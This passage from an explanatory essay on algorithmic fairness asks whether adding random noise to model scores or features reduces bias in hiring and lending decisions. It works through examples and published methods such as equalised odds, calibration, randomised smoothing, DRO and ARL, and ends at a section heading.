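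Meeting the four-fifths rule in the 400-place example would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3, three times the spread of the scores. This would cut the score's correlation with the outcome to less than a third of its original value. With unlimited places and a threshold of 0, meeting the rule would take less noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, but that would still roughly halve the correlation.

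An employer might not notice the improvement in any one hiring round. Sackett and colleagues calculated how often the ratio of selection rates falls below four-fifths when an employer hires 30 people from 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to a minority. With a standardised difference of 0.5, it does so in 88.5% of rounds. Noise of about s = 2.3 would reduce the difference to 0.2, but the ratio would still fall below four-fifths in 53.2% of rounds. Even with no difference, it does so by chance in 24.2% of rounds.

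### Replacing decisions with a coin flip

An organisation could also leave the scores alone and decide some cases purely by chance. Suppose it picks a share q of its cases at random, whoever the applicants are, and accepts each of those applicants with probability c. Each group's selection rate becomes

new rate = (1 − q) × old rate + q × c

The chance part is the same for both groups, so the gap shrinks to (1 − q) times its old size.

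If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% and 30%, the chance decisions must accept 40% of people to keep the overall rate at 40%. To raise the ratio between the groups' rates to 0.8, the organisation has to decide about 56% of cases by chance (q = 5/9). The rates become 44.4% and 35.6%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 8.9. The advantage of qualified over unqualified applicants also shrinks by 56%, so a 60-point difference in their chances of selection would fall to 27 points.

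A fair coin that accepts 50% brings the ratio to 0.8 when it decides half of all cases, but it raises the overall selection rate to 45%. The difference is much larger when selection is strict. If the original rates are 5% and 3%, using a fair coin in one case out of eleven brings the ratio to 0.8. The rates are then 9.1% and 7.3%, so the gap between them is almost unchanged. The organisation accepts twice as many people as before, and the coin selected more than half of them.

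Random changes can narrow the gap much more when they depend on people's groups. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, tested a deliberately naive method that turns randomly chosen rejections in the disadvantaged group into acceptances until the two selection rates match. In our example, reversing one in seven of group B's rejections would be enough to reach a ratio of 0.8. The naive method did better than many serious ones on the usual measures of bias and accuracy. Fish and colleagues still call it obviously unfair, because the choice of whom to help has nothing to do with the task, and they use the result to argue that low bias and high accuracy are not enough to show that a method is fair.

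### Random thresholds

An organisation can also concentrate randomness on the cases where the score is least informative. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) discusses random thresholds using an extreme example in which everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.51 and everyone else has 0.49. A fixed threshold of 0.5 accepts all of the first group and none of the second. If the organisation instead draws a separate threshold for each person, uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of acceptance is 55% for the first group and 45% for the second.

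The bank that lends by district is in a milder version of this position. Its repayment rates are 86% in the north and 74% in the south, and its threshold is 0.8. Suppose it draws each applicant's threshold uniformly at random between 0.7 and 0.9. A northerner then has an 80% chance of a loan and a southerner has a 20% chance. Since 80% of A and 20% of B live in the north, the approval rates are 68% and 32%, and the gap falls from 60 points to 36. Creditworthy members of B in the south now have some chance of a loan.

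The noise also reduces the bank's profit. A default costs four times as much as a good loan earns, so 100 northern loans bring in 30 units of profit and 100 southern loans lose 30. For every 100 applicants from each district, the noise cuts profit from 30 units to 18, a fall of 40%, the same as the fall in the gap. Profit falls because the noise weakens the influence of the district, which in this model is the only thing the bank knows about anyone's ability to repay.

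*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* concludes that random thresholds can reduce bias against subgroups, but that adding them is undesirable because they increase the variation between individual outcomes. It also notes that some such randomness already exists, for instance when courts randomly assign defendants to harsher or more lenient judges.

### When noise enters before the model

All these calculations are for noise added to finished scores, with no retraining of the model on noisy data. Automunge instead adds noise to the features, which the model then uses to compute a score. Teague describes the resulting predictions as centred on the model's original one. Their average is guaranteed to match the original if the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An error of +$1,000 in income then raises the score by exactly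 as much as an error of −$1,000 lowers it.

A non-linear model can break this balance. Suppose a lender uses the ratio of debt to income, and two applicants each owe half of what they earn. One owes $20,000 on an income of $40,000, and the other owes $50,000 on $100,000. If noise adds or subtracts $10,000 from each income with equal probability, the lower earner's ratio becomes either 0.40 or 0.67, which averages 0.53. The higher earner's becomes either 0.45 or 0.56, which averages 0.505. The noise averages zero dollars, but it raises both applicants' average ratios, and the increase is more than six times as large for the lower earner. If members of B tend to have lower incomes, the noise puts them at a disadvantage.

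In other models, noise draws the average predictions together. Many classifiers convert a total score into a probability with an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. Someone with log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour) of 2 has a predicted probability of 88%. If noise moves the log-odds to 1 or 3 with equal chance, the average prediction falls to 84%. By symmetry, the average prediction for someone at 12% rises to 16%.

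Small noise shifts a person's average score by roughly half the variance of the noise times the curvature of the model at that person's features. The score rises if the model curves upwards there and falls if it curves downwards. At the default setting, half the variance is only 0.00045 even when every entry receives noise, so the shift is negligible unless the model bends very sharply. The shift may not be negligible when the noise is large enough to matter for fairness, and the attenuation formula then no longer applies, because the noise changes the group averages as well as the spread.

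## Whether noise weakens the protected attribute in particular

The attenuation formula describes whole groups, but step 3 of the argument concerns individuals, since noise is supposed to reduce the protected attribute's effect on their outcomes. That would be attractive if qualifications kept their effect. If noise weakens every factor's effect equally, the claim is true but much less interesting.

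### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard definition. For every pair of people x and y, a randomised decision rule M must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people, including the constant L from the earlier version, and D is the distance between their outcome probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes.

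An organisation can always satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues look for the rule that satisfies it with the least loss to the organisation. They suggest that a regulator might impose the distance d, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want d to be public and open to revision.

The condition doesn't mention groups, but it limits the gap between their selection rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that this gap can't exceed the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to make its distribution match the other's. They also prove that some rule satisfying the condition reaches this limit if no two people are more than 1 apart. Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the groups are already nearly alike on the chosen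 measure.

The gap can otherwise be large. In one of their examples, a population of 1,000 includes a minority of 100, and credit scores divide everyone into two clusters that are far apart. The lower cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority. A lender that offers good terms to everyone in the upper cluster and nobody else treats similar people alike, but it makes the offer to 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority.

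A lender forced to equalize rates in a case like this can do little except give everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxing it between groups, which requires knowing each person's group. A later paper, *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024), proves a related conflict. Under certain assumptions, including that the original predictions differ between groups, the most accurate predictor that gives each group the same distribution of predictions breaks the Lipschitz condition, however loose the limit is. Allowing random adjustments does not change the best predictor.

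The conflict arises in the running example when an organisation gives both groups the same distribution while changing the scores as little as possible. It would lower every score in A by 0.25 and raise every score in B by 0.25. A person in A and a person in B who both scored 0 would then end up half a unit apart.

### The limit that Gaussian noise sets

Noise added to a score limits how much any one influence on that score can matter. Suppose the protected attribute, directly or through proxies, lowers someone's score by d. The organisation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and accepts everyone above a cutoff t. Someone with an original score of x has a chance of acceptance of

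Φ((x − t) / s)

and an otherwise identical person with the penalty has a chance of

Φ((x − d − t) / s)

The difference is largest when the cutoff lies halfway between the two scores. The first person is then d/2 above it and the second d/2 below it, so the chances differ by

Φ(d/2s) − Φ(−d/2s) = 2Φ(d/2s) − 1

With d = 0.5 and s = 1, the limit is 0.197, or about 20 percentage points. Without noise, the same two people could differ by 100 points. The limit applies to any decision rule that uses only the noisy score, including one with several cutoffs.

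| Noise (s) | Largest effect of a half-unit penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100 points |
| 0.25 | 68 points |
| 0.5 | 38 points |
| 1 | 20 points |
| 2 | 10 points |

In the first row, every score has Automunge's default noise, which gives no protection against a penalty of this size. If the score is a single feature and only 3% of entries receive noise, even enormous noise would leave a difference of at least 97 points between two people on opposite sides of the cutoff.

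The limit is a meaningful guarantee for individuals but a weak one for groups. With s = 1, the earthmover distance between the two groups in the running example is 0.199, so the guarantee permits a gap of up to 19.9 points. Even without noise, the gap never exceeds 19.7 points. This much noise lowers the peak gap to 14.0 points, but the Lipschitz condition alone does not imply this reduction.

### Two pairs of applicants

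The derivation is the same whatever makes the scores differ. For example, an employer might rank applicants by a score that reflects their ability but also penalises people from a district where most residents belong to one minority. The cutoff is 0. Ana and Bea are equally able, but Bea lives in that district. Carl and Dan live elsewhere, and Carl is more able than Dan.

| Applicant | Ability | District penalty | Score | Chance without noise | Chance with noise (s = 1) |
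|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 60% |
| Bea | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0% | 40% |
| Carl | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 60% |
| Dan | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0% | 40% |

The noise helps Bea, who deserved the same chance as Ana, but it helps Dan just as much and hurts Carl, who is more capable than Dan. To bring Ana's and Bea's chances within 5 points of each other, the employer would need noise with a standard deviation of 4, which would also shrink Carl's advantage over Dan to 5 points.

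Bea would need an ability of 0.75 to make up for her district and have the same chance as Ana. This is true at any noise level, including zero. Noise makes everyone's ability count for less, but the extra ability needed to offset the district penalty stays the same.

The definition of individual fairness leads to the same conclusion. If distance means difference in score, noise satisfies the Lipschitz condition for both pairs. If it means difference in ability, as a regulator would presumably insist, the distance between Ana and Bea is zero and they must have equal chances. No amount of noise makes their chances equal unless the employer replaces the score with a lottery. If the employer instead removed the district penalty, Ana and Bea would be treated alike, and the employer could still prefer Carl to Dan.

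### Small effects, large effects and replaced categories

A defender of noise could reply that it weakens small influences more than large ones. With a fixed cutoff, a tiny difference in score can change a no to a yes. With s = 1, a half-unit difference can change someone's chance of a yes by at most 20 percentage points, but a three-unit difference can change it by 87. If proxies usually shift scores a little and real qualifications shift them a lot, noise will suppress most of the bias and preserve the most important differences in merit.

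This is the best case for step 3, and it may fit some models, but the organisation can't tell from it whether its own model is one of them. In the earlier bank example, the decision was based entirely on the district. Small differences in ability are also very common among applicants near a cutoff, and noise suppresses those along with the small biases.

Adding noise only to the feature an organisation suspects does not isolate the problem if that feature is numeric. If the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, noise in one feature adds a random amount to the total score, which blurs the effect of every other feature too.

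Categories are different because Automunge replaces them instead of adding noise to them. Suppose living in the north adds 0.5 points to a score, and in half of all cases the software replaces the district with one drawn at random from the whole population. The average advantage of northerners falls to 0.25 points, while the average effect of an exam mark stays the same. Here noise weakens the proxy in particular. But someone has to know which column is the proxy, and an organisation that knows this could get the same average result by halving the district's weight in the formula. By default, Automunge replaces 1% of the entries in every selected categorical column, so the average effects of a district and a university degree in such a model both fall by 1%.

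### Averaging the noise away

Noise can make a model individually fair without anyone's case depending on a random draw. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, do this with randomised smoothing, a method that other researchers developed to protect models from adversarial examples. The software adds noise to a person's record, runs the model, saves the answer and repeats this many times. The output is the share of runs that returned each answer. If 5,990 of 10,000 runs return yes, the output for yes is 59.9%.

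They prove that with Gaussian noise on a single feature, the shares for two people who differ by d can differ by at most

d / (s√(2π))

For d = 0.5 and s = 1 this is 0.199, just above the exact limit of 0.197. With several features, the user gives each one a weight w and adds noise to it with variance 1/(2πw). The difference in shares is no greater than the weighted distance between the two people, which is the square root of the sum of each feature's weight times its squared difference. This holds for every pair of people and any yes-or-no model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

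The kind of fairness this provides depends on the weights. A regulator who distrusted a feature could give it a low weight, which would add more noise to it and limit its influence more tightly. In their experiments, Yeom and Fredrikson instead used weights proportional to those of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on the same data, so features that predicted the outcome well received less noise. With these weights, a proxy that predicts well would keep much of its influence, and the smoothed model would still pass the test.

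The experiments used four data sets, covering income, reoffending, involvement in shootings and epileptic seizures, with 100,000 noisy runs for each record. With that many runs, the output for any given pair is within one percentage point of the guarantee with a probability of at least 99.98%. Models smoothed with Gaussian noise roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of the logistic regressions. On the seizure data, the smoothed network stayed within 0.2 points of the original network's 96.6% accuracy for two of the three distance measures, while the logistic regression reached 82.2%. The experiments measured accuracy and confidence but did not compare outcomes between protected groups.

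With perfect averaging, the same record always produces the same shares. Yeom and Fredrikson stress that their smoothed model is deterministic and outputs a list of probabilities. Such an output works well when the outcome can vary by degree. A charity dividing money between applicants could give Ana $5,990 and Bea $4,010, with no random draw and no sudden jump at a cutoff.

Suppose the employer must say yes or no, and accepts everyone whose averaged share is above 50%. Ana gets the job and Bea does not, as before the noise. For a single score with symmetric noise, the averaged share exceeds 50% exactly when the original score exceeds the cutoff, so the procedure changes nobody's decision. Yeom and Fredrikson note that this kind of cutoff is incompatible with the fairness guarantee. Dwork and colleagues prove that later processing cannot break the condition if it uses only the outcome the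 rule drew, but a cutoff on the average uses the probabilities. An organisation that must say yes or no can keep the guarantee by drawing lots with those probabilities instead of applying a cutoff.

### Noise aimed at one group

To make noise affect a protected attribute in particular, researchers usually use information about that attribute to decide where the noise goes. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, change only the records of the group that a model serves worse. The model stays as it is, which suits an organisation that bought it from a supplier and can't retrain it.

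The method starts with a sample of people whose group is known. For each record in the disadvantaged group, it estimates how the gap would change if records like that one became slightly more common. It then makes records that shrink the gap more common and records that widen it rarer, and repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. The result is a target mix of records. A second calculation finds how to turn the real mix into the target mix with the least overall change to the records. This step is random because a given record may turn into any of several others, with set probabilities.

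On a standard data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the original model predicted a high income for 12.6% of women and 30.4% of men. After the repair, the figure for women was 31.2%. The method achieved this with a target mix in which the share of women with "married" in their records rises from 18% to 39%, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rises from 6% to 13%. The noise therefore moves women's records in a particular direction, towards features that the model associates with high incomes.

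The repair made the model less accurate for women. The share of the time it ranked a randomly chosen high-earning woman above a randomly chosen low-earning woman fell from 89.5% to 75.8%. Repairing for equal opportunity reduced accuracy much less. The share of high earners whom the model missed was originally 16.1 points higher for women than for men. This repair cut the difference to 0.4 points, while the ranking figure fell only to 88.0%. The method was less successful on data about reoffending, where it reduced the same type of gap from 13.7 to 8.8 points.

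This approach requires group membership for everyone in the sample used to design the repair. It also requires it for every new person, because group membership determines whose record the software changes. Wang, Ustun and Calmon recommend the approach only where treating groups differently is legal and ethical. US lenders, for example, may use age in credit scoring. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a loan applicant could apply repeatedly until the random change produced an approval.

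*FairNVT* adds noise to a learned representation of the sensitive attribute. It uses group labels to train the part of the network that receives the noise. When the model is in use, it adds fresh noise to that part without needing to know anyone's group.

Its experiments separate the effect of the noise from the effects of the other components. In one task, a classifier had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether the person was smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained another network, called an attacker, to guess gender from the representation the classifier used. The table gives results from single runs, with and without the noise and a training penalty for unequal selection rates.

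| Version | Attacker's accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Accuracy at detecting smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.9% | 14.1 points | 93.1% |
| Noise only | 54.2% | 14.8 points | 93.0% |
| Penalty only | 98.9% | 8.6 points | 92.7% |
| Both | 53.0% | 9.8 points | 92.8% |

With the noise, the attacker could do little better than guess gender, but the gap between men and women did not shrink. The penalty reduced the gap, although the attacker could still identify gender almost perfectly. In another comparison, which used each version's most accurate settings, adding noise to the other components reduced the gap from 12.3 to 9.1 points. Other settings could also differ between the versions, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of the noise.

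The attacker's failure is also weak evidence that the noise removes information about gender. The classifier's representation has two halves, and only one contains noise. In the full method, an attacker using just the half without noise identified gender 68.3% of the time, but an attacker using both halves was right only 52.1% of the time. The second attacker had all the information the first had, so the noise must have made gender harder to identify without removing the information. When the attacker averaged over 50 draws of noise for each image, its accuracy rose to 92.5%.

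The researchers also tried adding noise to the whole image representation, with the fairness penalty in place. The gap fell from 10.5 to 7.0 points, below the full method's 9.1, but accuracy at detecting smiles dropped from 90.2% to 86.4%. As expected from the example of the two pairs, adding noise to everything can reduce the difference between groups, but it also makes the model worse at its task.

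*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison of noise with and without a group direction. It works with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written prompts and tends to draw a chief executive as a white man. The method uses a small set of prompts labelled by gender or race to find the directions in the program's internal representation that separate the groups. It removes much of this group information and then adds noise along those directions, with sizes drawn from the labelled examples. It needs group labels for the example prompts but not for new ones.

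The fairness score for gender is twice the share of pictures that show the less common gender, so an even split scores 1. Adding noise along the group directions scored 0.455, which corresponds to a share of about 23%. Adding Gaussian noise without regard to those directions scored 0.167, or about 8%, barely above the 0.136 scored when the step that removes group information was skipped. Using the group direction was not enough by itself, since moving every prompt by the same amount along it scored only 0.242.

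This noise is meant to produce variety, and no applicant loses a job because a model randomly draws a man or a woman. So although Fu and colleagues provide evidence that undirected noise is a poor way to change how a model represents gender, their results can't show how directed noise would affect the quality of decisions about people.

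## Fairness methods that randomise, and methods that need no group data

There are many alternatives to group-blind noise. The most useful things to know about each are whether it randomises decisions once deployed and whether it needs the protected attribute. Some methods need the attribute only during setup, while others need it for every new person.

| Method | Random in use? | Group data needed to set it up? | Group needed for each new person? |
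|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind noise | Yes | No | No |
| Reversing decisions at group-specific rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding some predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drawing from a mixture of models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gathering more information on hard cases | No | Yes | In one version |
| Training for the worst-served cases | No | No | No |

Only group-blind noise is both random and free of group data. The other random methods use group data to calculate how much randomness to add and where, so their users can aim for a chosen result. The repair of women's income records worked this way.

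### Reversing decisions at group-specific rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds, and showed how to reach both without retraining a model. For equalised odds, their method reverses some of the model's decisions at random. Each group has two probabilities: p₁ is the chance of a yes for someone the model accepted, and p₀ is the chance for someone it rejected. A group's true positive rate then becomes

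new rate = p₁ × old rate + p₀ × (1 − old rate)

and the same formula gives the new false positive rate.

Suppose half the applicants in each group are qualified. The model selects 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, yet qualified applicants in B are three times as likely to be rejected as those in A. Setting p₁ to 0.75 and p₀ to 0.25 in group A reverses a quarter of its decisions.

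| | A before | A after | B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected, of 200 | 180 | 140 | 140 |
| Unqualified and selected, of 200 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 120 | 120 |

Equalised odds now holds because A has three times as many wrong decisions as before, while B is no better off. Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimise the expected loss from errors. If both kinds of error count equally, no other method that satisfies equalised odds using only the model's yes or no and the applicant's group makes fewer errors here.

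An organisation without group data could reverse a quarter of the decisions in both groups at random. B's rates would become 60% and 40%, and each gap would halve from 20 points to 10. But B's wrong decisions would rise from 120 to 160. To close the gaps completely, the organisation would have to reverse half of all decisions at random, which is the same as deciding every case by coin toss.

The group-specific method tolerates some errors in the group records. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, assume that the records used to set the probabilities contain errors but that each new applicant's group is correct. If a random fifth of the records in the example were wrong, the model would appear to select 86% of qualified people in A and 74% in B. The method would then reverse only a sixth of A's decisions, cutting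 the gaps from 20 points to 6.7. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, even with wrong records, the method can't make either gap larger than it was originally if two conditions hold. The mistakes must be unrelated to the model's decisions among people with the same group and outcome, and the two groups' rates of mistaken records must add up to no more than 100%. They also give examples where the method increases a gap when one of these conditions fails.

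### Why one threshold per group is not enough

If the model produces a score, the organisation could give each group its own fixed threshold. This is enough for equal opportunity but not always for equalised odds, because changing a threshold moves the true and false positive rates together. The pairs of rates a group can reach with a single threshold therefore form a curve. When the score predicts better in group A than in group B, the two groups' curves may meet only where the organisation selects everyone or nobody.

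Choosing between two thresholds at random lets group A reach points below its own curve. Suppose a strict threshold selects 50% of qualified and 4% of unqualified people in A, and a lenient one selects 90% and 46%. If a coin toss determines which threshold applies to each person, the rates are 70% and 25%. A single threshold with the same false positive rate might select 80% of the qualified people. The coin toss makes A's decisions less accurate so that their rates can match B's, but it affects only people who score between the two thresholds.

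Hardt and colleagues calculated how fairness rules would affect a lender's profit, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 with data on race and later defaults. They assumed that lending to a set of borrowers is profitable when more than 82% of them do not default. One threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity, with a fixed threshold for each racial group, earned 92.8%. Equalised odds, with random decisions between two thresholds, earned 80.2%, and equal selection rates earned 69.8%. Equalised odds reduced profit because the lender had to judge every group as poorly as the one whose defaults were hardest to predict.

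### Withholding predictions to keep scores calibrated

Many models give a score to a judge or doctor, who then makes the decision. The score should mean the same thing for every group. A score is calibrated if the outcome occurs as often as the score predicts at every level, so that it occurs for 60% of the people who score 60%. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for scores that are calibrated within each group and have equal error rates across groups. When the groups have different rates of the outcome, only perfect predictions can be calibrated and satisfy equalised odds, which requires both false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups. Pleiss and colleagues therefore required equality for only one of these rates, or for one weighted sum of the two.

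Their method replaces some people's scores with the group average. Suppose 50% of A and 40% of B repay their loans. Among people who repay, the average score is 82% in A and 74% in B, which is 18 and 26 points short of a perfect score. Giving everyone in A the group average of 50% would leave repayers there 50 points short. To match B, the method withholds the real score from a share α of group A:

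α = (26 − 18) / (50 − 18) = 0.25

A quarter of A, chosen at random, now score 50% regardless of their records. The scores stay calibrated because half of these people repay. However, the average score of people in A who do not repay rises from 18% to 26%, while in B it is still 17%. The change closes one gap of eight points but widens the gap between non-repayers in A and B from less than one point to almost nine.

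Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the scores must be calibrated, no method can do better without a better model. They still call the method unsatisfactory, because it makes predictions worse for one group and withholds information from randomly chosen people. On income data, it equalised one error between women and men but increased the difference in the other. On heart-disease data, the weighted errors of middle-aged and older adults were already almost equal, so it changed little. It could not equalise false positives between Black and white defendants in data from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, because even giving every white defendant the group average would not have made the errors large enough.

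### Drawing from a mixture of models

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that trains a model to minimise errors plus a penalty for breaking a chosen fairness condition. The algorithm then adjusts the penalty according to how far the model broke the condition, and trains again. After many rounds it has a collection of models, each with a probability. When a new person applies, the software draws one model at random according to these probabilities and uses its decision.

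Suppose one model selects group A at a rate 12 percentage points higher than group B and makes errors in 14% of cases. Another selects group B at a rate 4 points higher than group A and makes errors in 18% of cases. If the software randomly assigns a quarter of applicants to the first model and the rest to the second, the gap in selection rates is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, and the error rate is 17%. Among the types of model the organisation can train, a single model with no gap might make more errors or might not exist. Each applicant is still assessed by a model that favours one of the groups.

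The mixture needs the protected attribute in training but not for new applicants. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on data about incomes, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. To make the comparison fair, they gave every method the attribute for new cases too. The mixture generally matched or beat the other methods, including that of Hardt and colleagues.

Their results also cast doubt on how much the randomness helps. They tried searching a grid of penalty weights and keeping a single, non-random model. This sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but performed almost as well as the mixture on new cases. The search becomes too slow with several groups, because with four it has to cover three dimensions for equal selection rates and six for equalised odds. *FIFA* (2022) points out that an organisation using the mixture must store all the intermediate models, which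 is harder when they are large neural networks.

### Gathering more information instead

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, collect three criticisms of the methods of Hardt and Pleiss and their colleagues. The first is that randomising wastes information the organisation already has. The second is that it is unfair within a group, because chance determines who gets a random decision, and some of those people may have quite clear cases. The third is that no group prefers the result. In the example with 400 applicants per group, group A would prefer the original model and group B would be indifferent.

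One proposal is to vary how much information an organisation collects about each person. In one version, the amount depends on the person's group, so the organisation might record 20 facts about each person in a group that is hard to predict and 10 about everyone else. In the other version, the amount depends on the individual. The software starts with a few facts and requests more until the predicted probability is high or low enough, or further questions stop helping. With limits of 10% and 90%, an applicant who reaches 93% after three questions is finished, and one at 60% has to answer more. The organisation can use this second version without knowing a new applicant's group, but the designers need group data to choose limits that equalise the errors.

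Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested the methods on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where the task was to identify poor households, and on standard data sets on income, German credit and heart disease. Every method had the same average budget of facts per person. On the household and income data, group budgets achieved calibration and equal opportunity with substantially lower error rates in both groups than randomly withholding predictions did. For equalised odds, group budgets beat randomly reversing predictions on the household, credit and heart data at most balances between false positives and false negatives, and personal budgets tended to do better than group budgets. On the income data, group budgets could not produce equalised odds.

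These gains depend on information being scarce. If a bank already holds every useful fact about its applicants, it can equalise errors with group budgets only by ignoring some facts about the group it predicts better. This too wastes information and makes that group worse off. Noriega-Campero and colleagues also count every fact equally against the budget, and leave the effects on applicants' time and privacy for later work.

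Defenders of randomising can also reply that if there is no more data to collect, and equal errors and calibrated scores are both required, no less harmful alternative exists, as Pleiss and colleagues proved. Hardt and colleagues argue that their conditions make the organisation bear the losses from poor predictions, which gives it a reason to improve them for the group it understands least. The claim that no group prefers the result also assumes that decisions in one group do not affect the other. If places are limited, a random rejection in group A may open a place for someone in group B.

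These replies do little to support group-blind noise. Such noise does not equalise errors between groups unless it turns the decision into a complete lottery, and an organisation without group data cannot tell which group's predictions need improving.

### Training for the people a model serves worst

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can be low even when a model does badly on a small group. Suppose one model is wrong for 10% of a group of 900 people and 40% of a group of 100, an average of 13%. A second model is wrong for 14% and 20% of the same groups, an average of 14.6%. Ordinary training favours the first model, while training that minimises the error of the worst-served group favours the second, which halves the smaller group's error.

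Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) both try to reduce errors for badly served people without knowing who is in which group, whereas random noise adds errors. DRO trains a model to perform well on the least favourable mix of cases within a set distance of the real data, which in practice gives more weight to cases with large errors. ARL trains a second model to find combinations of features where errors are common, and gives those cases more weight. Either method can produce a fixed model that treats identical records identically.

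According to Wang and colleagues, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can concentrate on outliers and noisy data instead of a disadvantaged group. The regions that adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) finds need not match race, sex or any other protected attribute. In some experiments, improving the worst-served cases also brought groups closer to equalised odds, but it does not necessarily equalise selection rates. A lender could have equally low error rates in two groups and still approve a much larger share of applicants in one of them.

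### How these methods compare

Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on data about health coverage, employment, law school admissions and hospital readmissions. They ran each one ten times and measured the difference between men and women. Four did consistently well: a method that reweights the training cases, Agarwal and colleagues' mixture, a method designed for unreliable group records, and ARL. The mixture made its predictions without data on each new person's sex.

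ARL's success is encouraging because it never used sex, and a check found no obvious proxy for sex in the data. But the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. ARL and DRO were stable and close to equalised odds on the law school and hospital data, but so were ordinary models with no fairness method. Neither reached equalised odds on the employment data, and their results on the health coverage data varied a lot between runs. The method of Pleiss and colleagues was one of the two least fair by equalised odds, which is unsurprising because it can equalise only one kind of error. None of the 14 methods added group-blind noise to its predictions.

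In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) tested DRO and ARL against their own method, Reckoner. All three train without race or gender. Reckoner uses two networks, one starting from cases that are easy for a simple model and the other from cases that are hard for it. The first network is repeatedly updated with some of what the second has learned. The table shows the average of the absolute differences in true and false positive rates, in percentage points, between racial groups in the first two data sets and between men and women in the third.

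| Method | Reoffending | Income | Attractiveness in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 23.1 | 11.6 | 17.2 |
| ARL | 23.0 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Reckoner | 17.5 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Reckoner without its noise | 17.9 | 5.8 | 12.0 |

Reckoner's accuracy was within 0.6 points of ARL's on all three data sets. The noise in the last row is "learnable", meaning that a small network learns what to add to the records so that the main model predicts better. It is therefore quite unlike Automunge's noise. Removing the learnable noise made little difference.

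They also sorted the reoffending cases by how confident a simple model was. Below 60% confidence, the largest difference between racial groups in any of the error rates was 13 points. Above 80%, the differences were 35 to 37 points. Moderate prediction-time noise mostly changes decisions near the cutoff, where the model is least confident, so in data like these it would barely change the largest differences.

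In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues list dozens of newer methods, many of which guess the missing attribute or learn it from a small labelled sample. They conclude that methods aimed at the worst-served cases cannot guarantee fairness for any particular demographic group. They also warn that researchers usually simulate missing group data by deleting a column from a complete data set. Real gaps may follow a pattern, for instance if the people most worried about discrimination are the least likely to state their race.

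### Checking the result still takes group data

For all the results above, the researchers had data on everyone's group, even when the method did not use it. Ghosh and colleagues stress that an organisation adopting ARL would need such data to test the method and then monitor it, since it could perform worse as applicants change. Noise needs the same checks, but a bank that adds it because it has no group data cannot tell from its own records whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

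An auditor needs group data for only a sample of people, but the sample can't be tiny. If it has 1,000 people from each group, and about 40% of one group and 30% of the other are selected, the estimated gap in selection rates is accurate to within about four percentage points either way. Comparing independent samples of this size from before and after a change gives a margin of about six points, which would reveal a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10 but not from 10 to 8. Running a model with and without noise on the same people would measure the change more precisely.

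The group data may also be in a separate source, such as a census. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives a method for finding every combined distribution consistent with the separate sources, and so bounds the possible gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves 70 of 100 applicants from the north of a city and 40 of 100 from the south. In the census, 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners belong to group A, and everyone else to B. If approval within each district is unrelated to group, the approval rates are 64% for A and 46% for B, a gap of 18 points. Without that assumption, A's rate could be anywhere from 10 points below B's to 70 points above it, so the bank could not be sure which group was at a disadvantage.

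A trusted third party can hold the sensitive records and run the tests. Wang and colleagues note that this depends on enough people volunteering their data and brings legal costs and a risk of leaks. The organisation also cannot check the group records itself.

Even complete group data would not settle whether a gap is unfair. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders, one whose score uses a feature that merely reveals race, such as the language spoken at home, and another whose score measures wealth, which determines repayment and is correlated with race. Race, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only those three variables can distinguish the lenders, although most people would probably judge them differently.

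## How noise can widen differences between groups

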